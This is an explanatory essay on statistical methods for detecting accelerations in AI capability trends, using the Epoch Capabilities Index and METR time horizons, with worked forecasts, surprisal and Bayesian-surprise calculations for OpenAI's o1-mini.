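# Detecting changes in AI capability trends with surprise scores

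## Trends in AI capability and what counts as a break

People who track AI progress usually test each new model and plot its result against its release date. For several years the points have fallen close enough to a line that forecasters extend it to predict how well the next year's models will perform. Sometimes a new model scores well above the line, and forecasters have to decide whether the result is an outlier or the line is wrong. To decide this statistically, they need a statistical model of past progress, a way to score how far a new result departs from it, and a test of whether the trend has changed.

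*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), published in March 2026, revisits a forecast that shows how hard it can be to decide whether a trend has broken. Cotra works at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. In January, the strongest model METR had measured, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a human engineer five hours. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra, suspecting that progress had sped up, guessed 24. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The old doubling time of seven months would have predicted an increase from five hours to only about 6.4 over that period. But the 95% confidence interval on the new estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which was consistent with both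 the old trend and a large departure from it. Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally but still abandoned the forecast as too conservative, partly because Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's set with estimated lengths above eight hours.

### Many benchmarks on one scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of scored questions or tasks, and any single one is a poor measure of long-run progress. Weak and very weak models both score near zero, while good and excellent models both score near 100%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress, points out that a benchmark can only distinguish between models that score in the middle of its range, and estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

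The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by placing many benchmarks on a single scale, 41 of them according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index. It rests on a latent-ability model, meaning a statistical model that gives each AI system a hidden number for its ability and infers that number from test results. The technique, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners needed to compare students who had sat different exams. In the version that Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, each AI model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and together they give the score to expect:

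expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. The slope determines how fast the expected score rises with capability around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

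Models that took more than one benchmark make it possible to place all models on a common scale. Suppose models X and Y both took an easy benchmark, and models Y and Z both took a hard one. Y's two scores show roughly how much harder the second benchmark is, so X can be compared with Z even though they took no benchmark in common. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once with a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each. A model's published ECI is the mean of the plausible values for its capability, with a 90% interval around it. The fit does not use release dates, so the method does not force the index to rise steadily over time.

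The index's scale is arbitrary, since adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the expected scores unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. As Epoch AI notes, a rate in points per year therefore means nothing on its own, but a change in that rate is meaningful. This makes the index well suited to detecting changes in slope, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind it, lists the detection of rapid accelerations among its uses.

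### Task length as a measure of ability

METR's time horizon borrows from the same theory but takes its unit from human work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, began by paying skilled professionals to attempt software tasks against the clock, and for most tasks took the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. They then ran AI models on the same tasks, about eight times each, and marked every run a success or a failure. For each model they fitted a logistic curve:

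probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon for 80% success was roughly a fifth as long as the one for 50%. A β of about 0.6 per doubling of task length reproduces that gap. With that β, a model would have a 35% chance of success on tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon and a 23% chance on tasks four times as long.

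A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, and an AI model may finish such a task in much less than two hours. The model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

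For the time horizon, METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans, before any AI model attempts it. For the ECI, Epoch AI has to infer difficulty from the models' own scores. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the ECI can combine many benchmarks because it isn't tied to an outside measure of difficulty, but that this also makes its units harder to interpret. The time horizon is easy to interpret, but it covers mostly software work.

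### Why the horizon needs a log scale

Suppose a time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every six months. After three years it has risen through 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours to 64. On a linear axis, the early points are bunched near the bottom, and the latest gain, 32 hours, is larger than all the earlier gains combined. The same would be true at every doubling, so someone looking for a break on such a chart would find one each time, even though the doubling time stayed the same.

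A logarithmic axis gives each doubling the same height, so steady doubling becomes a straight line. It also suits the measurement errors, which are more symmetric as ratios than in minutes. In the revised estimates that METR (2026) released in January, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. The estimate is 1.9 times the lower bound, and the upper bound is 2.3 times the estimate.

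On the time-horizon chart, a straight line means a constant doubling time. Kwa and colleagues regressed the logarithm of the horizon on release date and found a doubling time of 212 days for 2019 to 2025. METR's later revision gives shorter doubling times when the fit starts in 2023 or 2024, so the line may already have steepened once. The exponential form is an empirical result, since METR also tried linear and hyperbolic curves on the models released up to March 2025 and both fitted much worse.

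The ECI needs no logarithm because its formula depends on the difference C − D, just as METR's depends on log h − log t, so capability on the ECI corresponds to the logarithm of METR's time horizon. A straight line on an ECI chart means a gain of a constant number of points per year. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. Linear growth in the ECI can therefore represent the same progress as exponential growth in the time horizon.

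This analysis assumes that equal multiples of time horizon represent equal gains in capability. Nguyen and Fithian estimate that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains, and METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while individual horizons were less robust. Judging a break from one new model relies on these less robust estimates.

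### Outliers, level shifts and slope changes

A model can land above the trend line for three reasons. An *outlier* is a result off the trend that doesn't affect later results, either because the test went wrong or because it happened to suit one model. A *level shift* is a one-time jump, after which progress continues at the old rate from a higher starting point. A *slope change* is a lasting change in the rate of progress.

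The following scores are invented. They are on an ECI-like scale and rise five points a quarter, with one new model each quarter and no noise.

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 130 | 135 | 140 | 145 | 150 | 155 | 160 | 165 |
| Outlier | 130 | 135 | 140 | 145 | 155 | 155 | 160 | 165 |
| Level shift | 130 | 135 | 140 | 145 | 155 | 160 | 165 | 170 |
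| Slope change | 130 | 135 | 140 | 145 | 155 | 165 | 175 | 185 |

In quarter 5 the old line predicts 150 and the new model scores 155. At that point an outlier, a level shift and a slope change would all have produced the same five scores, so only later results can distinguish them. The excess over the old line goes 5, 0, 0, 0 after an outlier, stays at 5 after a level shift, and grows 5, 10, 15, 20 if the pace has doubled.

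Noise makes the three cases take longer to tell apart. If scores typically scatter by three points either way, a score of 158 in quarter 6 is consistent with both the outlier (155) and the level shift (160), but fits the slope change (165) poorly. Two quarters later, the expected score for the slope change is 15 points above that for the level shift, which is still only five points above that for the outlier. An observer can therefore learn fairly soon that progress has not doubled in speed, but remain unsure for much longer whether there was any lasting change.

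The size of the first excess also gives some evidence about its cause. If progress doubles from five to ten points a quarter, the next quarterly result is only five points above the trend line. A slope change alone would produce a 20-point excess after one quarter only if progress ran at five times its old rate, so a very large first excess suggests an outlier, or a level shift with or without a slope change. This inference is weaker when there are long gaps between models, because even a modest speed-up can then build up a large excess before the next result.

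Recording only frontier points, the models that scored higher than every earlier one, can hide evidence that progress is still on its old trend. In the outlier row, the quarter 6 model only ties the record, so it would be left out. If the outlier had been larger, several normal models would have been left out.

### Predictions and the two ways to be wrong

Judging whether a result is too high requires a *baseline*, a statistical model of past progress. In the table, the baseline is the line rising five points a quarter. The line gives a single number for the next model, which no real model will match exactly, so the baseline must also supply a *predictive distribution*, the range of results to expect next with a probability for each. Cotra's January forecast was a simple example. Its median for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more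 than about 40. A good predictive distribution accounts for the scatter of individual models and for uncertainty about the line's position, which is considerable when the line is fitted to only a dozen or so points.

Suppose that the scatter in the invented series is bell-shaped with a standard deviation of three points, that the line is known exactly, and that an observer declares a change whenever a result is at least five points above it. When nothing has changed, chance alone will produce such a result (a *false alarm*) about one time in twenty. If the pace has doubled, the first result will on average be five points above the line, so the observer catches the change half the time and otherwise misses it for now (a *missed change*). Raising the threshold to ten points reduces false alarms to fewer than one in 2,000 results, but the observer then misses the same doubling on its first result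 about 95% of the time.

No threshold eliminates both false alarms and missed accelerations. More results help, because if the trend is faster, results keep rising further above the old one, while chance deviations are temporary. Epoch AI reports that it could reliably detect a two-fold speed-up within two to three months in simulated data, but this was a simple scenario in which the acceleration began at a single clean breakpoint.

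Statisticians have three families of methods that can help detect a change in a capability trend. A *posterior predictive check* tests whether data simulated from the fitted baseline resemble the real data. *Bayesian surprise* measures how much a new result should change beliefs about the trend. *Changepoint detection* estimates whether, and when, the process generating the results changed. These methods can lead to different conclusions. For example, a result that is very improbable under the baseline may barely change beliefs about the trend if the baseline allows for occasional outliers and the new score looks like one.

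## Preparing the record of past results

Before testing for a break, an analyst has to turn model releases into a series of dates and scores. This means deciding which models to include, what date to give each one, what scale to use and how to handle scores that are later revised. Any of these choices can create a false break or hide a real one, and an analyst who makes them after seeing a surprising result can bias the test towards either conclusion without noticing.

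### Which models count

Epoch AI estimates that the ECI frontier for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Four months should therefore add nearly five points. Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026 give very different gains for the previous four months, depending on which models count:

| Rule | End of April 2026 | End of August 2026 | Gain |
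|---|---|---|---|
| Best score by any model | 161.7 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | 0.8 |
| OpenAI's standard flagship | 158.7 (GPT-5.5) | 161.1 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 2.4 |
| Anthropic's newest Opus | 155.9 (Opus 4.7) | 161.6 (Opus 5) | 5.7 |

Progress appears to almost stop when we track the frontier, but to run slightly ahead of the trend when we track Opus. Part of the difference comes from OpenAI's Pro versions, which use more computation on each answer. GPT-5.5 Pro scored three points above GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI's data contain no Pro version of GPT-5.6. The frontier rule therefore compares OpenAI's standard model from July with its Pro model from April.

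If the record includes every release, the average depends on the mix of models. On 9 July 2026 OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6, which scored 161.1, 158.9 and 156.2. The gap between the highest and lowest scores equals about four months of frontier progress, and the three scores are hardly independent evidence about the trend. The early part of Epoch AI's list also includes many small open models, one of which scored 54 in April 2023. If labs release fewer small models, or Epoch AI tests fewer, the average rises even though no model has improved.

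With a list of named flagships, an analyst can choose each model before seeing its score, so disappointing results stay in the record. But labs change their product lines. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored higher than any Opus model, so an analyst following "Anthropic's flagship" had to decide whether to switch to it.

Frontier points fit the question most people ask, which is how capable the best AI has become, but they are harder to analyse statistically. The frontier after *n* releases is the highest of the *n* scores so far. A model that scores below its true ability usually never enters the record, while a model that gets a lucky score enters, and later models then have to beat that score. The errors therefore tend to be positive and depend on one another, which violates ordinary regression's assumption that errors are independent and average zero.

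The frontier also stays flat between records. Claude Fable 5 set the record on 9 June 2026 and still held it in mid-August, when Epoch AI's trend line was two points above it. A list of frontier points has no entry for those weeks, so a line fitted to the list does not account for them.

A running maximum can rise just because labs release more models. Suppose all the leading models in a quarter have the same true ability, and their scores scatter around it with a standard deviation of two points, roughly what Epoch AI's intervals imply for recent record-holders. On average, the highest score will be 1.1 points too high with two such models and 3.1 points too high with ten. If the number of serious competitors grows from two to ten, the frontier rises two points with no improvement in the models, as much as it would in seven weeks of real progress. An analyst can allow for this by simulating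 every release and then taking the running maximum of the simulated scores, as in the real data.

The frontier can also be defined in more than one way. Epoch AI tracks reasoning and non-reasoning models separately, and contrasts the first group's 14 points a year with the second's 6. Five of the ten record scores among non-reasoning models came after the first reasoning models, and each was below the best reasoning score at the time. A line through the other five, which were records among all models, rises only about 2.3 points a year. With that slope, the speed-up looks like a factor of six instead of a little over two. The five-point fit is fragile because it depends heavily on GPT-4's score of 126, whose 90% interval runs from 121 to 130. Still, either set of records could be called the frontier, so an analyst who doesn't choose one in advance can pick the ratio after seeing the results.

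### Which date to use

When a trend rises 14 points a year, or about 1.2 a month, moving a model's date by a few months can make an ordinary result look surprising. OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. Epoch AI uses the release date, which puts o3's score of 147.1 only 1.4 points above the trend line. With the December date, o3 would be about six points above the line, well outside Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 144.6 in March 2025, would no longer have set a record. A good reason to prefer the release date in this case is that the o3 OpenAI released differed from the one it had demonstrated.

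Internal completion dates would be better for studying how fast labs improve their models, but outsiders rarely know them. Release dates work well as long as the delay between completion and release stays about the same. If labs cut that delay from six months to two over a year, the public would see 16 months of progress in 12. The trend would look a third faster for that year and then return to its old rate at a higher level, even though the labs had been improving their models at the same rate throughout.

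The date a score becomes available also matters. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 six days later. METR published a time horizon for Opus 4.5 on 19 December but did not publish one for Gemini 3 Pro until 3 February 2026. A test that processes results in order of model release would therefore use Gemini's score first, even though observers got it six weeks after the one for Opus 4.5. METR also warns against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable models. At one point the list had no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

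The same problem is worse with unreleased models. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic made available only to selected organisations, appears in METR's series but not in Epoch AI's. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models can affect whether Mythos Preview looks like a break in the trend. Outsiders often can't check data on unreleased models. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A record limited to public models lags behind what the labs have, but anyone can reproduce it.

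The analyst also has to choose where the record begins. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January revision, estimates that the time horizon grows about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. A baseline that starts in 2019 averages the two periods, so a new model that keeps up the recent pace will look surprisingly good against it but ordinary against a baseline that starts in 2024.

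### Stretched scales

Raw benchmark scores distort progress most near the bottom and top of their range. In the formula behind the ECI, the expected score rises at a rate of α × p × (1 − p) per point of capability, where α is the benchmark's slope and p is the current expected score. The same small gain in capability therefore moves the score about a fifth as much at 95% as at 50%. As a result, steady progress seems to speed up as models leave the floor of a benchmark and slow down as they approach its ceiling. In training experiments, the choice of scoring metric alone can also produce apparent jumps.

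The time horizon avoids these limits as long as the test includes hard enough tasks, but its units may still vary in size along the scale. METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship from the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. They treated each task's difficulty as a hidden quantity and modelled average difficulty as a flexible curve, f, of the logarithm of human time. The estimated curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so half-hour tasks were barely harder for the AI models than two-minute ones.

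To check that the curve didn't just fit old data better, they repeatedly left out about a fifth of the 79 task families and predicted the results on the omitted families. Their estimates were more accurate than the straight-line version's on all 12 measures, though most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

The flat stretch matters for anyone looking for a break. On this model, the 50% horizon h is the task length at which average difficulty matches the AI's ability:

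f(log₂ h) = ability

Where f is flat, a small gain in ability produces a large gain in h. Suppose difficulty normally rises by one unit per doubling of task length, but by only a quarter of a unit per doubling between 2 and 30 minutes, and ability rises by one unit every six months. The horizon doubles every six months until it reaches 2 minutes, goes from 2 to 30 minutes in about half a year, and then returns to doubling every six months. On a log chart this looks like a sharp acceleration followed by a slowdown, although ability rose steadily.

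METR's published chart is largely free of this distortion. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability estimates and plotted them over METR's horizons, the two series were almost identical (R² = 0.996). METR's straight-line assumption makes its numbers less accurate as horizons but leaves them close to a measure of ability. The more accurate horizons would be worse for detecting breaks because they would include the false acceleration. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, but they warn that longer tasks could bring new flat or steep stretches, and that checks on a straight-line model would not detect them.

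### Whether capability has a natural axis

The ECI and the time horizon both assume that the chance of success follows a logistic curve. Test results rank AI models fairly reliably, but the distances between them depend partly on this assumption. A different S-shaped curve could fit about as well and put the same models at different distances. An acceleration means that these distances are growing, so finding one may depend on the choice of curve.

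*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) estimated models' time horizons on a set of mathematical programming puzzles in two ways. One analysis used METR's logistic curve, and the other assumed that the success rate decays exponentially with the time a human needs. The two analyses ranked the models very similarly, but their horizon estimates matched only in order of magnitude.

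The objection extends to the apparent acceleration around 2024, which appears in both measures. METR's test suite combines very short software tasks with much longer projects. A project with 20 steps succeeds only if every step does, so raising the success rate per step from 95% to 97% raises the chance of finishing from 36% to 54%. Longer tasks may therefore separate similar models more sharply than short ones. If so, steady improvement will seem to speed up once the best models move from the short tasks to the long ones.

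The ECI may be distorted in a similar way, because many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time as the reasoning models that do well on them. The ECI's separate slopes correct for this only if the logistic shape is right for every benchmark. If this argument is right, the two measures share a distortion, and their agreement is only weak evidence that progress accelerated.

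The best reply is that an analyst can test for a break without a true scale of capability, provided they fix the scale in advance and limit their conclusion to it. For example, they could conclude that "the ECI is rising faster than its past trend predicted". Someone who planned around a forecast of the time horizon needs to know when that forecast has failed, regardless of what a doubling of the time horizon means for capability.

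Comparing labs is also a direct way to look for a distortion in the scale. If the scale is stretched over some range of scores, every lab should seem to speed up or slow down when it crosses that range, whatever the date. A real change in the pace of progress should show up at about the same date for labs at different levels. For example, the non-reasoning frontier took 18 months to go from 126 to 133 on the ECI, starting in March 2023. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, went from 125 to 133 in under eight months of 2024, also with non-reasoning models. The scale alone can't explain the difference, because both crossed the same range. But catching up is easier than leading, so this comparison doesn't prove that the whole field sped up.

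I take from this that a break in one index is evidence about that index, and that agreement between the ECI and the time horizon deserves less weight than agreement between two independent measurements would. Measures built in other ways would provide better evidence. Even on a fixed scale, the data may not be enough to determine the shape of the trend. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four reasonable trend models to METR's results. The models fit the past results about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

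### Measurement error

Errors in time horizons matter differently depending on whether they affect all models or only some. METR treats the human time for each task as known exactly, although it often rests on a few attempts. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's value instead. When ErnestScribbler carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation, the confidence intervals for individual horizons widened by 14%. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28–47%. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3.

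The doubling time hardly changed because multiplying every horizon by the same number shifts the whole line on a log chart without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length changes the slope, and therefore the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test one possible source of such an error, that METR's stronger contractors attempted the harder tasks. If they did, the estimated lengths of the long tasks would be too short, the latest horizons would be too low, and real progress would be faster than the chart shows.

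Repeated runs of a model on the same task reduce the error less than independent runs would. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if the runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%. Counting each run as a separate piece of evidence therefore makes the error bars too narrow.

The 80% horizon is not an independent check on the 50% horizon. METR (2026) explains in a January note that both come from the same two-parameter curve. If a model gets better at very long tasks, its 80% horizon can even fall, because the curve becomes less steep.

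The problem is worst at the top of the range, where a break in the trend would first appear. METR's limit is 16 hours because there are too few longer tasks, and Cotra adds that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses. Models with true horizons of 20 and 60 hours may therefore get similar results. It is safer to record such a result as "above 16 hours" and calculate how likely that was under the baseline than to treat an uncertain estimate as precise.

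In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues extended METR's measurements with new tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that many of the new tasks would take humans far longer than the old ones, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. METR also added open-ended tasks that require judgement, on which the models did worse. METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Longer tasks make it possible to measure more capable models, but they also change what is being measured. If an analyst adds open-ended tasks to a series that previously contained only automatically checkable ones, progress may seem to slow when the tasks change.

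### When old scores change

Epoch AI estimates all ECI scores together, so a new benchmark, or new results for an old model, can change the published scores of models released years ago. Only the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 stay fixed, because they define the scale. If new data suggest that one of these two models was better than previously thought, other models' scores change instead.

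Small revisions can also change which models count as frontier points. In Epoch AI's record, GPT-5 Pro counts because it scored 0.3 points higher than GPT-5, and o3-pro because it scored less than half a point higher than o3. Both margins are much smaller than the uncertainty in the scores.

METR has also revised its horizons. It published its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026 and corrected a modelling mistake on 3 March. According to METR (2026), the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. During those eleven days, an observer's figures for recent models could have been up to a quarter too high. Because the mistake affected recent models most, it also made the trend look steeper than it was.

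A backtest applies a method to past data to see whether it would have detected a change in time. If it uses today's scores, it gives the method information that nobody had then, including corrections and the results of later benchmarks. A fair backtest needs the scores as they stood on each date. Where no one saved them, an analyst can approximate them by re-estimating the index from only the benchmark results available at the time.

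Joining old and new versions of a measure can also make a change in the test look like a change in capability. When METR moved to a larger task suite in January 2026, it did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so it combined their old horizons with new ones for later models. The doubling time stayed at 196 days, which is reassuring about the long-run trend. But if the new suite gave systematically higher horizons, the join would produce an apparent level shift, so some models need scores on both versions.

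### Freezing the data and rules

An analyst can prevent most of these problems by fixing the data and rules before the next model comes out:

1. Save a dated copy of all scores and their intervals, including those of models that set no record. Give each model both a release date and the date on which its score became public.
2. Write down which models count, precisely enough that someone else could apply the rule without seeing the scores. It should cover Pro versions, several releases on one day, ties and unreleased models.
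3. Choose the start date of the baseline, one main scale and the range over which that scale is reliable. Decide how to record results outside the range.
4. Keep the benchmark difficulties and slopes at their saved values and estimate only the new model's capability. If it took too few of the saved benchmarks, re-estimate all the scores and refit the baseline to them. A new score should never be compared with a line fitted to an older version of the index.
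5. Name a few alternative versions of the analysis, such as flagships instead of frontier points, and commit to reporting the results of all of them.
6. Publish the rules with a date, and log every later correction along with the verdict before and after it.

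## Scoring how surprising a new result is

Once analysts have frozen the record and the rules, they can forecast the next result and score how far the actual result departs from the forecast. OpenAI's o1-mini is a good test case. It was one of the first two reasoning models, both released on 12 September 2024, and scored 136.64 on the ECI. The previous record was 130, set by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that June. The scores below are Epoch AI's revised ones from September 2026.

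### From a fitted line to a forecast

The baseline is a straight line through the five frontier points from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* forecasts the frontier similarly, by extrapolating from models that were the best available when they were released.

| Model | Release date | Score | Fitted line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 126.19 | 125.77 | +0.42 |
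| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 126.51 | 127.98 | −1.47 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 127.61 | 128.23 | −0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.80 | 128.45 | +0.35 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.00 | 128.68 | +1.32 |

The method of least squares picks the line that makes the sum of the squared differences as small as possible. That line always passes through the average score (127.82) at the average date (4 February 2024). Its slope is

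slope = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / S, with S = Σ(t − t̄)²

where t is a model's release date in years, y is its score, and a bar marks an average. S measures how widely the dates are spread. Here the slope is 2.416 / 1.052 = 2.30 points a year. OpenAI released o1-mini 0.606 years after the average date, so the forecast for it is 127.82 + 2.30 × 0.606 = 129.21. The actual score was 7.43 points higher.

Whether 7.43 points is a lot depends on how wrong the forecast could be, and it could be wrong for several reasons. Individual models scatter around the line even when the line is right. The squared differences in the table add up to 4.58, and dividing by 3 and taking the square root gives an estimated scatter, s, of 1.24 points. (The divisor is 3 rather than 5 because fitting a level and a slope uses up two of the five data points.) The height of the line is also uncertain, since it comes from an average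 of only five scores. Finally, the slope is uncertain, and an error in the slope does more damage the further the forecast is from the average date. Together these give the standard deviation of the forecast error:

forecast SD = s × √(1 + 1/n + (t* − t̄)²/S)

where n is the number of points and t* is the date of the new result. For o1-mini the three terms are 1, 0.20 and 0.35, so the forecast SD is 1.24 × √1.55 = 1.54 points. For a model released a year later it would be 2.4 points, entirely because of the last term. The standardised gap is 7.43 / 1.54, or about 4.8.

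If the analyst knew the true scatter, the standardised gap would follow a normal distribution. But the scatter is estimated from only five points, which may lie unusually close to their line by luck. In that case s is too small and every later gap looks too big. Student's *t* distribution allows for this with fatter tails, which get fatter as the degrees of freedom decrease. Here there are n − 2 = 3. A Bayesian analysis with flat priors on the level, the slope and the logarithm of the scatter gives exactly the same distribution after averaging over every combination that could have produced the data, so this is the predictive distribution for the next result. Its central 90% runs from 125.6 to 132.8.

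Epoch AI uses the same components to calculate its published prediction intervals, but also accounts for measurement error. It refits the trend to 500 resampled versions of the index, calculates a *t* distribution for each, and averages the distributions.

### Tail probability and surprisal

The *tail probability* is the chance that the baseline gave to a result at least as high as the one that occurred. For o1-mini it is 0.0085, or about 1 in 120. The answer changes enormously if the analyst pretends to know more than five points can show:

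| Treated as known exactly | Standardised gap | Tail probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.8 | 1 in 120 | 6.9 bits |
| The scatter | 4.8 | 1 in 1.5 million | 20.5 bits |
| The scatter and the line | 6.0 | 1 in 1.1 billion | 30.0 bits |

The last column gives each probability p as a *surprisal*, −log₂(p). Rafi and Greenland (2019), in *Semantic and Cognitive Tools to Aid Statistical Science*, explain the unit with coin tosses. A result with a surprisal of *s* bits is as improbable as *s* heads in a row from a fair coin, so o1-mini's score was about as surprising as seven heads in a row. Each extra bit halves the probability. The 5% threshold common in science is only 4.3 bits, or slightly more than four heads in a row.

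Surprisal can also be calculated from the probability density at the exact score instead of the tail probability, but the result then depends on the units. The baseline gave o1-mini's score a density of about 0.003 per point, which is 8.3 bits if scores come in whole points and 11.7 bits if they come in tenths. The tail probability doesn't depend on the units, but it requires choosing whether to count only high results or low ones too. Counting both would double the probability and take one bit off the surprisal.

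Rafi and Greenland stress that a surprise score tests a hypothesis together with every assumption behind the calculation. For o1-mini, these include a straight trend, bell-shaped scatter, independent errors (which frontier points violate) and a correctly measured o1-mini result. A high surprisal is evidence that the hypothesis or at least one assumption is wrong, but it doesn't show which, and it doesn't support any particular alternative, such as faster progress. *On the Ambiguities of Incompatibility in Frequentist Inference* (2025) adds that surprisal compares a result with coin tosses, and that no number of bits is universally high. The number of bits that should trigger a warning depends on how harmful false alarms and missed changes are.

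### Months ahead of trend

Someone who plans around a forecast may care less about bits than about how much time they have lost. *Months ahead of trend* measures this time by dividing the gap by the slope. For o1-mini, that is 7.43 / 2.30 = 3.2 years, or 39 months. The old trend line would not have reached o1-mini's score until December 2027.

This figure depends on the slope, which is uncertain. The slope's standard error is s/√S = 1.21 points a year, which gives a 90% interval from −0.5 to 5.1. If the true slope were 5.1 and the line still passed through the average point, o1-mini would be 13 months ahead. If the slope were zero, the line would never reach o1-mini's score. The reasoning frontier has since gained 14 points a year, and at that rate a gap of 7.43 points equals about six months of progress.

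The intervals are wide even with better data. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put Anthropic's Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend in cyber capabilities, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. Dividing by an uncertain slope tends to produce lopsided intervals like this one. I would report months ahead of trend only alongside the gap in points and the slope used to convert that gap to months.

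### How far a result moves beliefs

An observer doesn't always learn much from an improbable result. Any particular pattern of static on a television screen is extremely improbable, but a viewer learns no more from one pattern than from another. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* calls this the snow-screen paradox and traces it to the neuroscientist Laurent Itti and the computer scientist Pierre Baldi, who proposed instead measuring surprise by how much an observer's beliefs change.

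Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, start with an observer who has a probability for each possible model of the world. New data turn these prior probabilities into posterior ones through Bayes' theorem. *Bayesian surprise* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the posterior from the prior:

Bayesian surprise = ∫ p(m | D) log [p(m | D) / p(m)] dm

Here m is a possible model and D is the new data. The ratio is the observer's belief in m after seeing the data divided by the belief before, and the integral averages the logarithm of this ratio over the updated beliefs. If the data leave beliefs unchanged, every ratio is 1 and the surprise is zero. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*, which is about 1.44 bits. Itti and Baldi use base 2 and call the unit a "wow".

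When the beliefs about a quantity form a bell curve both before (mean μ₀, standard deviation σ₀) and after (μ₁, σ₁), the integral has a closed form:

Bayesian surprise = ln(σ₀/σ₁) + (σ₁² + (μ₁ − μ₀)²) / (2σ₀²) − ½

The score for o1-mini measures the change in belief about the slope, with the scatter held fixed at 1.24 points. Before the result, the estimated slope is 2.30 points a year, with a standard deviation of 1.21. Refitting the line to all six data points gives 5.06, with a standard deviation of 1.06. The three parts of the formula are 0.13, 3.01 and −0.5, for a total of 2.6 nats, or 3.8 wows. Nearly all of this total comes from the change in the estimate, which is more than twice the original standard deviation.

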